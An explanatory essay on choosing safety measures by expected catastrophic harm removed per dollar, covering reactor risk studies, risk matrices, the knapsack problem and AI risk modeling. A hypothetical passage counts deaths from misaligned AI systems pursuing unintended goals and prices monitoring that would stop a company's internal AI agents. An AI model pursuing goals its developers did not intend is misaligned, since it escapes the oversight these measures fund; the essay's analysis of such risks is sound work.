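# Choosing between safety measures by the catastrophic harm they prevent

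## The choice and the ideas it needs

Ranking safety measures by the catastrophic harm they prevent is a way to decide how to spend a limited safety budget on a dangerous technology. Analysts estimate how much each measure would reduce the expected size of a catastrophe, compare that reduction with the cost, and recommend the most cost-effective measures first. American nuclear regulators have been working toward this since the 1970s, and other agencies have applied similar calculations to road deaths and air pollution. Researchers have recently begun trying this approach on advanced AI, for which they have much less data.

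Nobody can afford every safety measure. A power company with money for one improvement to a reactor might have to choose between a spare cooling pump, better training for the control-room staff and a stronger containment building. Each would help in some accidents but not in others. Knowing how well each one does its job isn't enough to choose between them, because a very reliable pump may guard against a fault that would almost never have hurt anyone outside the plant.

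### Terms

A measure, often called a "mitigation", is anything people do to lower risk, such as fitting a filter, building a barrier, writing a procedure or delaying a launch. A failure mode is one distinct way a system can go wrong or be misused, such as a relief valve sticking open. The route to catastrophe is the chain of events from the failure to large-scale harm. For example, after the valve sticks, coolant escapes, the operators misread their instruments, the fuel melts and radioactive material gets out of the building.

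Most failures stop partway along the route to catastrophic harm. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a short history of reactor risk studies, describes how the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania got most of the way. A relief valve failed to close, the controls indicated that it had closed, the coolant boiled and part of the core melted. But no significant dose of radiation reached the public.

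Expected harm is the sum of the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. An accident that would kill 5,000 people and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a given year contributes five expected deaths a year. That figure is an average over many years. Typically, centuries would pass with no deaths from such an accident, and then 5,000 people would die in a single year.

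For failures that recur, it helps to split the probability in two:

expected harm per year = failures per year × chance that one failure leads to catastrophe × harm in the catastrophe

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines risk through the same three terms. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does too, but it counts attempted attacks instead of failures. Splitting risk this way is useful because a safety measure can act on any of the terms. Locking a door cuts the number of attempts, an alarm lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and an evacuation plan reduces the harm when one does.

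Two more terms account for cost. The cost-effectiveness ratio is the expected harm removed divided by the cost, so a measure that removes ten expected deaths a year for $5 million a year has a ratio of two expected deaths per million dollars. Net benefit is the value of the harm removed minus the cost. Both must be in the same unit, usually money, so somebody has to put a price on a lower risk of death.

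The price in common use is the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people or governments will pay for small cuts in the risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives that total as the current American figure, for analyses with a base year of 2025; the figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. It is a price for small risks spread over many people, not the worth of a particular person. At that price, the measure that prevents ten expected deaths for $5 million has a net benefit of $137 million a year.

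### Why counting prevented failures misleads

A hypothetical system has two failure modes. Failure A is a nuisance that happens 100 times a year, and each occurrence has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Failure B happens once in ten years, but each occurrence has a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing as many. One safety measure would prevent 90% of A failures, while another would prevent only 20% of B failures.

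| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per year | 100 | 0.1 |
| Chance that one failure leads to catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths in the catastrophe | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of failures the measure stops | 90% | 20% |
| Failures stopped per year | 90 | 0.02 |
| Expected deaths avoided per year | 90 | 200 |

The measure against A prevents 4,500 times as many failures as the measure against B, but less than half as many expected deaths. Even a perfect measure against A would save only 100 expected lives a year, half of what the mediocre measure against B saves. If the two cost the same, the measure against B is the better choice.

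An organization could easily get this wrong. The staff who deal with A have ninety fewer incidents to report every year and can show their managers the drop. The measure against B stops one failure every fifty years, so the staff responsible for it will probably have no success to show during their careers.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed one-in-a-hundred chance that B leads to catastrophe. If that chance were below about one in 220, the measure against A would be the better choice. B happens once a decade, so measuring the chance by observation would take thousands of years. Real comparisons have the same weakness, and much of the work in this field consists of finding ways to estimate such chances without direct experience.

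### Where the method comes from

Choosing between safety measures by the catastrophic harm they prevent derives partly from the cost-benefit analysis of regulation. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began such analyses voluntarily in 1976, according to its *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. In February 1981 President Reagan ordered executive agencies to prepare them for all major rules and to act only where the benefits to society exceeded the costs. President Clinton replaced that order in 1993 with one that kept cost-benefit analysis. Neither order bound the NRC, an independent agency, but it chose to follow the spirit of both.

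Cost-benefit analysis needs a figure for the harm that a rule would prevent. An analyst can estimate the harm from road accidents by studying past crashes, but in the early 1970s there was very little evidence of that kind for reactor meltdowns. Engineers had already tried for two decades to calculate the odds of one, without success. Bartel traces the effort to a 1953 memorandum by a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford. The statistician proposed breaking a disaster into a chain of small malfunctions, estimating the odds of each one and combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic answers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a reactor could fail, and nobody on the project understood both reactors and statistics.

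A 1957 government study described the consequences of a worst-case accident but gave no credible probability for them, and some of the experts consulted for the study refused to estimate one. In the mid-1960s a contractor estimated the chance of a catastrophic accident at between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion per year. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, sensibly declined to rely on the estimate because its range covered eight orders of magnitude.

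This changed partly because fault trees arrived from the aerospace industry. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works back through every combination of smaller faults that could produce it. In 1972 the commission put Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, and its own Saul Levine in charge of a team of more than 50 people, who applied the technique to two reactors. Their Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) came out in 1975 and was the first full-scope probabilistic risk assessment, which identifies what can go wrong and estimates how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

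The study's most useful finding was that small leaks mattered much more than people had thought, and large breaks mattered less. This reordered the priorities of regulators, who had built their safety rules around dramatic accidents, above all a large break that drains the reactor's coolant. The finding is a real counterpart to the invented case of A and B, though here the less dramatic failure deserved more attention, which shows that ranking by expected harm doesn't inherently favor either rare or common failures.

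The study's probabilities fared worse. In 1978, a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had badly underestimated its uncertainty and had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It was a small leak made worse by operator error, the kind of accident the study had flagged. The NRC's historian, Tom Wellock, writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that the accident rescued the method, and that by 1982 the NRC's chairman was calling it important for setting research and inspection priorities.

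One accident is weak confirmation, but the study seems to have been better at showing where the danger lay than at proving it was small. Its sponsors had wanted that proof, and the poker-hand comparisons that officials drew from the study for the public relied on its absolute numbers, which were its weakest part. Choosing between safety measures depends mostly on the relative numbers.

### Why AI developers now face the same choice

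Companies that build the most capable AI systems could take many measures to reduce risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) catalogs measures ranging from board oversight and risk registers to the physical protection of model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained system. These measures compete for money, staff, computing power and time.

Safety measures now take enough time, money and computing power to slow AI development. In August 2026, OpenAI described its response to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to early signs that a coming model might have critical cyberattack abilities in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company relies on monitoring its models, on alignment (training them to behave as intended) and on security measures that limit what they can reach. It paused reinforcement learning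 (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI said the stronger security brought "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

A cost-effectiveness ratio needs both that 20% and an estimate of the harm that monitoring removes. OpenAI gave no such estimate, so an outsider cannot tell whether the same computing power would have done more good in, say, alignment research. This gap is common. Murray and colleagues point out that AI companies' safety frameworks, the policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do, set thresholds for capabilities and not for risk. The companion study by Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, concludes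 that without a measure of risk, "we cannot know by how much the mitigations reduce risk". The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise describes a shortage of shared metrics for how safeguards perform in real use.

Expert surveys only partly fill the gap. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged a range of AI risks, first under business as usual and then assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The experts expected those efforts to lower the average severity of each risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Even then, they gave all 24 risks at least a 5% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, and five stayed above 10%, among them dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. These results are a good reason to think the choice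 between measures matters, but they offer little help in making it, because the experts judged a bundle of efforts rather than single measures. Points on a severity scale also can't sensibly be divided by dollars, since the step from four to five may represent far more deaths than the step from one to two.

Attempts to do better are limited by missing data, as work on reactors was. Anterola and colleagues applied the formula to cyberattacks, but they chose the success rates and attack volumes themselves for illustration. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number.

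### Which measure first, and how much in all

People who argue about safety spending often confuse the question of which measure to buy first with the question of how much to spend in total. The two questions require different information.

Deciding which safety measure to buy first requires only the ratio of harm prevented to cost. If one measure prevents four expected deaths per million dollars and another prevents two, we don't need to put a value on a life to see that the first is the better buy. Getting the order right can bring very large gains. Tengs et al. (1995), in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, gathered cost estimates for 587 ways of saving lives in the United States. The median injury-prevention measure cost $48,000 per year of life saved, while the median toxin-control measure cost $2.8 million. Costs vary widely within each group, but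 at the medians, a dollar moved from toxin control to injury prevention would save about 58 times as many years of life.

Deciding how much to spend requires an exchange rate between harm and money, or some other rule for when to stop. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency said in a January 2026 rule on gas turbines that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of cleaner air while it looked for other techniques. Its reason was that the dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than they deserved, a complaint much like the Lewis committee's. The agency will still estimate how much pollution each rule prevents, so its analysts can work out which of two controls removes more of a pollutant per dollar, but they cannot tell from that figure alone whether either control is worth its price.

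The ratio can also mislead a buyer who can pick only one option. For example, one filter design might remove ten expected deaths a year for $5 million, while a better design removes thirty for $30 million. The cheaper design has twice the ratio, but the extra $25 million for the better one removes twenty more expected deaths at $1.25 million each. That is far below the Transportation Department's $14.2 million per death prevented, and the better design's net benefit is nearly three times as large. The NRC quotes a White House budget office warning against choosing by the ratio in such cases.

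Net benefit also provides a stopping rule, which is to keep buying measures until the next one costs more than the harm it would prevent is worth. Not everyone accepts this rule for catastrophic harms, and even the NRC does not apply it alone. Before requiring a new safety improvement for reactors in general, NRC staff check whether the remaining risk is already acceptably low. If it is, they can drop the proposal even when its benefits would exceed its costs.

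## Choosing the harm to count and tracing the routes to it

Before analysts can compare safety measures, they have to decide which harm to count. They could use expected deaths, expected money lost, the probability that losses pass a fixed threshold, or the probability of an irreversible loss, such as human extinction. The choice can change which safety measure ranks first.

### Four ways to count harm

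A hypothetical technology can have two kinds of accident. The larger would kill 2 million people and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. The smaller would kill 900,000 and has a one-in-100 chance. Two measures cost the same, and each halves the chance of a different accident. The regulator defines a catastrophe as a million deaths or more.

| | Measure against the larger accident | Measure against the smaller accident |
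|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the accident | 2,000,000 | 900,000 |
| Chance per year without the measure | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance per year with the measure | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Expected deaths avoided per year | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Cut in the yearly chance of a catastrophe | 1 in 2,000 | None |

The measure against the smaller accident prevents 4.5 times as many expected deaths as the other measure, but it has no value under the threshold because 900,000 deaths don't count as a catastrophe. An evacuation plan that would cut the deaths in the larger accident from 2 million to 1.1 million also has no value under the threshold, though it would save an expected 900 lives a year.

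Thresholds are still useful to regulators because they are easy to state and check. Murray and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. Regulators can use such a rule to decide whether an aircraft is safe enough to fly, but it is less helpful for choosing between safety measures, where expected deaths seem the better default.

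Measuring harm in money lets analysts add wrecked buildings and lost work to deaths, but someone must first put a price on the deaths. It works best where the harm is mainly financial, and Murray and colleagues use dollars in their models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Counting only irreversible losses would give both measures in the table a score of zero if society could recover from either accident. That choice makes sense for people who think ending humanity's future would be far worse than even a very large number of deaths.

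### Listing failure modes without gaps or overlaps

The next step is to list the failure modes that could cause the chosen harm. Harm from a missing failure mode goes uncounted, and harm that falls under two overlapping ones is counted twice.

People who know a system well can still miss ways it could fail. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the work of two teams at English teaching hospitals. The teams had studied how their hospitals gave two antibiotics, using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which people map a process and list how each step could fail. The researchers found 22 relevant incidents in three years of the hospitals' own reports, and the teams had foreseen the type of failure in only 13. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had listed. The teams would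 have found this failure by reading the incident reports.

Catastrophes leave few incident reports to study. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those nobody has imagined yet. Because an analyst can't assign a probability to an event nobody has described, the paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. Insurers in the United States already do something similar for terrorism. For one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that goes off on a given street corner in Atlanta, with a given wind, and spreads radioactive cesium across part of the city.

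Overlaps usually come from categories that sound distinct. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has one category for dangerous capabilities and another for weapons and cyberattacks, and it acknowledges that an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong in both. Adding up the expected harm from the two categories would count some deaths twice.

An event tree helps prevent this. It starts from one failure and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. Since a safeguard can't do both, no two end points describe the same outcome, and analysts can safely add up their expected harm. A fault tree works backward from the disaster to its causes, so using both trees gives analysts two chances to notice a missing route. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to adapt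 both kinds of tree to AI.

### The six-step method for AI risks

Murray and colleagues turn such lists into numbers in six steps. They intend the method for several kinds of AI risk, including biological weapons and loss of control, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Combining every type of attacker, target and attack in the source lists gives 560 possibilities, far too many to model. The modelers drop the implausible ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defense targets, and favor those with a historical record. They also look for scenarios where AI would make attackers more skilled, let them attack more often or make a new kind of attack possible. They admit that this favors familiar attacks, but argue that new kinds will probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, an argument that gets weaker the longer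 the model is used.

In the second step, they apply the three-term formula for expected harm to each scenario. They split the frequency of attempts into the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker, because AI could raise either. They also break the probability of success into the steps an attacker has to complete.

Suppose ten criminal groups each make four attempts a year. An attacker can get into a company's network by tricking an employee, which works 30% of the time, or by exploiting a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the attacker tries both and the two are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. The attacker must then install malicious code, which works half the time, so 22% of attempts succeed. At $5 million per success:

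40 attempts × 22% × $5 million = $44 million a year

This makes it easier to see where a measure would prevent the most harm. Staff training that halved attackers' chance of tricking employees would save only $12 million a year, because attackers could still use the software flaw. Monitoring that halved their chance of installing the code would save $22 million, because every attack has to get past it.

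Finer splits make each number easier to estimate. But an expert who estimates the overall chance of a break-in may allow for methods that nobody has listed, and a model that contains only listed methods leaves them out. Murray and colleagues stop splitting once an expert can estimate a step. They also leave out steps that aren't essential to the attack, and steps that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one, because including those would count one obstacle twice.

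The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, from historical rates, past cases and expert review. To check that reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of past cases.

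The fourth step is to choose evidence of what an AI model can do. Analysts mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and work on many models. A benchmark is only useful while the best models still fail many of its tasks, so analysts must keep replacing benchmarks as AI improves. A high score is not enough to establish the level of risk because, as Touzet and colleagues point out, it leaves out who might attack, whom they would target and how the harm would follow.

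In the fifth step, experts use those scores to estimate uplift, the increase in an attacker's success or number of attempts that a tool provides. For each of about five test tasks of rising difficulty, they estimate how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step if that task were the hardest the AI model could do. They answer alone, discuss their answers, and revise them. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the relevant field, so Murray and colleagues also experiment with using language models to simulate experts.

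The sixth step combines the estimates. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert considers plausible and calculates the total each time. An analyst can use the resulting distribution to find either the expected damage or the probability that damage exceeds a given sum, so people who count harm in different ways can use the same model.

The totals are probably too low in some respects. They exclude harm from routes that the model leaves out, and their ranges describe uncertainty about average damage, so they can miss rare but very large losses. The calculation also does not account for the likelihood that more people will attack if attacks succeed more often. A measure that makes attacks fail may discourage some attackers from trying, but the model would not count that benefit.

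### Preventing a failure and limiting its harm

Some measures prevent a failure, while others limit the damage it does. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) separate the two with the same three-term formula, except that their first term is the chance that a single decision or software release fails, not the number of failures per year.

They argue that organizations spend too much on that first term, by making AI models more accurate, and too little on reducing the chance that a failure causes harm. That chance depends on how much a system does without human approval. They offer no data on spending, but their main example shows why the distinction matters.

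On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The system lost $440 million in 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. Srivastava and Sah assume that the firm could have lost at most $500 million and that a failure had a 90% chance of causing harm. They treat the actual loss as the expected loss, which implies that each software release had a 98% chance of failing.

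They then assess two measures. Closer oversight, with a five-minute kill switch and human approval of unusual orders, would cut the chance of harm to 15% and the expected loss to $74 million. Better testing would cut the chance of failure to 10% and the expected loss to $45 million. They describe these as reductions of 83% and 90%.

This compares expected losses with an actual one. The $440 million is what Knight lost on its worst day, while the $74 million and $45 million are averages over releases that go well and releases that don't. We can infer very little about the average from one disaster. A firm whose releases failed 98% of the time would be very unlikely to have stayed in business until 2012.

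The mistake could change the decision. If one release in 1,000 fails, the expected loss is $450,000 per release, and oversight saves $375,000 of it. A firm that makes ten releases a year would then save $3.75 million a year. Srivastava and Sah put the cost of expensive oversight at $1 million to $5 million a year, so it might cost more than it saves. Oversight would still reduce the expected loss by 83%, because that figure doesn't depend on how often releases fail. But the 90% reduction from testing would no longer apply, because tests that bring the chance of failure down to 10% don't help a firm whose releases already fail much less often.

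The kill switch also mainly reduces the size of the harm. If Knight had lost money at a steady rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $49 million. An analyst has to decide which term a measure changes, because entering the same effect under two terms would count it twice.

The paper's other example, an invented lender, makes a sounder comparison because both losses are expected losses. The lender's AI system decides 1,000 applications a month, 3% of its decisions fail, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. Human review lowers the share of failures that get through from 85% to 15%, which cuts the expected loss from $1.275 million a month to $225,000. The review costs $100,000 a month, so its net benefit is $950,000 a month.

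### Scores that look like expected harm

Many organizations rate their risks on simple scales instead of estimating probabilities. Two popular methods resemble an expected-harm calculation closely enough to mislead.

The first is the risk priority number, which is often used with FMEA. A team rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three ratings. But these scales are ordinal, meaning they show only the order of the ratings and not the distance between them. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no clear meaning.

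The score can rank two failures in the wrong order. Suppose each extra point of severity means ten times as many deaths, and each extra point of occurrence means ten times the frequency.

| | Failure C | Failure D |
|---|---|---|
| Severity rating | 9 (10,000 deaths) | 6 (10 deaths) |
| Occurrence rating | 3 (once in 1,000 years) | 5 (once in 10 years) |
| Detection rating | 5 | 5 |
| Risk priority number | 135 | 150 |
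| Expected deaths per year | 10 | 1 |

Failure D gets the higher priority, though C causes ten times as many expected deaths. This kind of compression matters more for rarer and larger disasters.

Very different faults can also get the same score. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, finds two car faults that each score 360 under the auto industry's manual. Both affect about one vehicle in three, but one is a safety hazard that strikes without warning and that engineers have a fair chance of catching at the design stage, while the other is a flaw in fit and finish that they can't catch. Wheeler suggests sorting by severity first and using the other ratings only to break ties. That avoids the bad arithmetic, but it ranks even the rarest severe fault above a slightly less severe one that happens every day.

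The second method is the risk matrix, a grid with categories of frequency along one side and categories of severity along the other. Each cell has a color, typically from green for low risk to red for high. Louis Anthony Cox argued against these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both are in the top frequency category, so their ratings depend on severity, and the ten-pound spill is rated a high risk and the one-ounce spill a medium one. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

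Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when the more severe hazards are the less frequent ones. Suppose severity and frequency each run from 0 to 1, always add up to 0.75, and count as high above 0.5. The matrix rates a hazard as medium risk if one of the two is high and as low risk if neither is. Frequency times severity is then below 0.125 for every medium risk and above 0.125 for every low risk, so a manager who followed the matrix would get every comparison between the two groups wrong.

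Risk matrices may work better on real hazards than Cox's concern suggests. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested that concern on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. The more severe infections were indeed rarer, but the matrix still ranked the real infections sensibly. It reversed rankings only when the researchers added invented infections that fitted the pattern in the data. They concluded that matrices can inform decisions but shouldn't determine them.

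Their data still show why a matrix is a poor tool for choosing between measures. The largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest, so a measure could remove 99.9% of a risk without changing its color. A much less useful measure would look like a success if it moved another risk just across a boundary.

Krisper would replace matrices with numerical ranges and probabilities. Rozell (2015), in *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats*, similarly recommends simple quantitative models, with managers reviewing the results. They seem to be right for ranking measures. Saying that something happens once every 100 to 1,000 years takes little more knowledge than calling it "unlikely", and an analyst can multiply those numbers.

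### Expert ratings of severity

The 2026 survey of 272 experts, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, let experts express uncertainty, which simple ratings don't allow. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Each expert rated only risks in their own areas, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

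The levels cover very different kinds of harm. A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. At the Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million per death prevented, preventing a million deaths would be worth $14.2 trillion, 142 times the financial threshold for the same level. The financial scale also has a gap between "severe" losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion, because the researchers raised the upper threshold after pilot tests without changing the lower level.

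These rankings also depend on what is counted. Without new safety efforts, competition between AI developers had a slightly higher average severity than the concentration of power (3.49 against 3.47 out of 5), but the experts gave it a lower chance of catastrophe by 2030 (16.6% against 18%). Both differences are small, and the uncertainty ranges for the two probabilities overlap almost entirely.

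When the experts assumed pragmatic safety efforts, average severity fell by a median of 0.44 points. The chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points, to 12%, and the chance from misaligned AI fell by about 8 percentage points, to 9%. MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* ranks the risks by how much their average severity fell, which could encourage spending first on the risks that fell furthest.

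That would be a mistake, partly because the steps on the severity scale aren't equal. Moving ten percentage points from "catastrophic" to "severe" lowers the average by 0.1, the same as moving ten points from "minor" to "negligible", but it could save far more lives. Comparing falls in the chance of catastrophe avoids this problem, but the researchers note that some falls may be larger partly because those risks started higher.

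The experts also judged a bundle of efforts rather than individual measures. The survey described the bundle so briefly that one expert may have pictured strict licensing laws while another pictured better content filters. The researchers didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, and they suggest a separate Delphi study to find out.

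## Calculating the harm removed and ranking by cost

After listing the failure modes and estimating the expected harm from each, analysts can work out how much of that harm a measure would remove. They estimate what fraction of each mode's expected harm the measure would prevent, multiply the two numbers, and add up the results:

harm removed = sum over all failure modes of (expected harm from the mode × fraction the measure removes)

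The measure removes an expected yearly harm of B = Σ Hₖfₖ, where Hₖ is the expected yearly harm from failure mode k and fₖ is the fraction of that harm the measure removes.

The fraction of expected harm removed has to account for all of a measure's effects on a failure mode. If a measure halves the chance that a failure leads to catastrophe and also makes the catastrophe 20% smaller, then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, of the expected harm remains. The measure therefore removes 60% of the harm, not the 70% found by adding the two reductions. The fraction is negative if the measure increases expected harm by making a failure more likely or more harmful.

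The expected harm should include only harm that the measure could affect. Anterola and colleagues separate the harm that people would cause without AI from the additional harm that AI makes possible, and a filter on an AI model can reduce only the additional harm. Suppose biological attacks would cause 6,000 expected deaths a year with AI and 1,000 without it. A filter that removes 40% of AI's contribution would avert 2,000 deaths a year, which is 40% of the additional 5,000. Applying the 40% to all 6,000 deaths would overstate the benefit as 2,400.

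### Three rankings of the same four measures

A hypothetical AI company estimates that its technology will cause 15,500 expected deaths a year. It attributes 5,000 of these to people using the technology to make biological weapons, 500 to people using it for cyberattacks, and 10,000 to misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

The company is considering four measures. A misuse filter would block many kinds of dangerous requests, while a cheaper hacking filter would block only requests for help with cyberattacks. Better security would make the model's weights harder to steal. With monitoring, the company would watch the AI agents it uses for its own work and stop them if they did something dangerous.

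| Measure | Cost per year | Biological misuse (5,000 deaths) | Cyber misuse (500 deaths) | Misaligned AI (10,000 deaths) | Expected deaths averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse filter | $10 million | 40% | 30% | 0 | 2,150 |
| Security for model weights | $50 million | 20% | 20% | 15% | 2,600 |
| Hacking filter | $5 million | 0 | 80% | 0 | 400 |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | $20 million | 0 | 5% | 25% | 2,525 |

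For example, weight security averts 1,000 deaths from biological misuse (20% of 5,000), 100 from cyber misuse and 1,500 from misaligned AI, for a total of 2,600.

The company could rank the measures by how well each works against its main target, by deaths averted, or by deaths averted per dollar, and each method gives a different order.

| Rank | Success against the main target | Expected deaths averted | Expected deaths averted per $1 million |
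|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hacking filter (80%) | Weight security (2,600) | Misuse filter (215) |
| 2 | Misuse filter (40%) | Monitoring (2,525) | Monitoring (126) |
| 3 | Monitoring (25%) | Misuse filter (2,150) | Hacking filter (80) |
| 4 | Weight security (20%) | Hacking filter (400) | Weight security (52) |

Ranking the measures by deaths averted exactly reverses their ranking by success. The hacking filter is the most successful measure, but it works against the smallest danger. Weight security removes at most 20% of the danger from any one failure, but it averts the most deaths because it helps against all three. It is also so expensive that it averts the fewest deaths per dollar.

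The ranking per dollar depends only on the relative sizes of the three dangers. If all three estimates were ten times too high, the order would stay the same. But if misaligned AI caused more than 17,100 expected deaths a year instead of 10,000, monitoring would move up to first place. If it caused fewer than 6,300, monitoring would fall below the hacking filter. The company's estimate of the danger from misaligned AI could therefore affect its choice more than careful tests of its filters would.

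### Spending a fixed budget

The ratio of deaths averted to cost is most useful when a company has a fixed budget and many separate measures to choose from, while net benefit is most useful when the company can still decide how much to spend.

In this example, all four measures are worth buying on net benefit, for a total of $85 million. At the Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million per death averted, weight security provides $36.9 billion in benefits a year for $50 million. It would still be worth its cost if the company had overestimated the deaths averted by a factor of up to about 740, and the other three measures have even more room for error.

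If the company has only $70 million, it can't buy every measure. If it buys in order of the ratio, it would choose the misuse filter, then monitoring, then the hacking filter. Together these cost $35 million and avert 5,075 deaths. The remaining $35 million isn't enough for weight security, so it would go unspent.

A better choice is to drop monitoring and buy the misuse filter, weight security and the hacking filter, which together cost $65 million and avert 5,150 deaths. That total ignores overlap between the measures, so it counts 130% of the harm from cyber misuse as removed, and correcting for this could change which set is best. Buying in order of net benefit also misses this set, because it leads to weight security and monitoring, which use up the whole budget and avert 5,125 deaths.

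Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem. Choosing measures by the ratio gives the best possible result if the company can buy part of a measure and get a proportional part of the benefit. It could then spend the leftover $35 million on 70% of weight security, bringing the total to 6,895 deaths averted. This is a useful upper limit, because no set of whole measures within the budget can exceed it. But 70% of a security program is unlikely to give 70% of the protection, because thieves look for whatever is left unprotected.

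Ranking by the ratio loses little here, but it can do much worse when one measure takes up most of the budget. Suppose one measure averts 10 deaths for $1 million and another averts 600 for $70 million. The cheaper measure has the better ratio, but a company with $70 million that buys it first can't afford the other, and averts 10 deaths instead of 600.

Checking every combination works for a short list of measures. Four measures have 16 combinations, counting the choice to buy nothing. Twenty have about a million, which a computer can still check quickly. Standard software can handle longer lists without trying every combination.

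The company may also want to reconsider its budget. The best set costs $30 million more than the set chosen by ratio and averts only 75 more deaths, or $400,000 per death averted. That is cheap by the Transportation Department's standard, but if the company raised its budget by $15 million, it could buy all four measures and avert another 2,525 deaths, for about $5,900 each.

### How American reactors are assessed

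American power companies have made this kind of calculation for real reactors. The NRC requires companies applying to renew a reactor's license to analyze "severe accident mitigation alternatives", unless an earlier environmental review covered them. These are changes to equipment, procedures or training that would make serious damage to the reactor core less likely or limit the release of radioactive material afterward. The agency developed its current policy after a 1989 court decision about the Limerick plant, according to its *National Environmental Policy Act Cost-Benefit Analysis Guidance*.

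The nuclear industry's standard template for this work is the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Severe Accident Mitigation Alternatives (SAMA) Analysis* (2005). Beaver Valley Power Station, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, used it. The plant's *Beaver Valley Unit 1 SAMA Analysis* covers the older reactor design and shows each stage of the calculation in detail.

The analysts start with a model of the reactor's current risk. One part estimates how often the core would suffer serious damage, another how much radioactive material would escape, and a third uses local weather, population and economic data to estimate the consequences. At Unit 1, the model predicts core damage about once in 51,000 years, and earthquakes account for about 60% of that frequency.

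The consequences depend mostly on the containment building around the reactor. The modeled economic damage outside the plant averages about $7,000 if the building stays intact and between $33 billion and $48 billion if it fails early, depending on how it fails.

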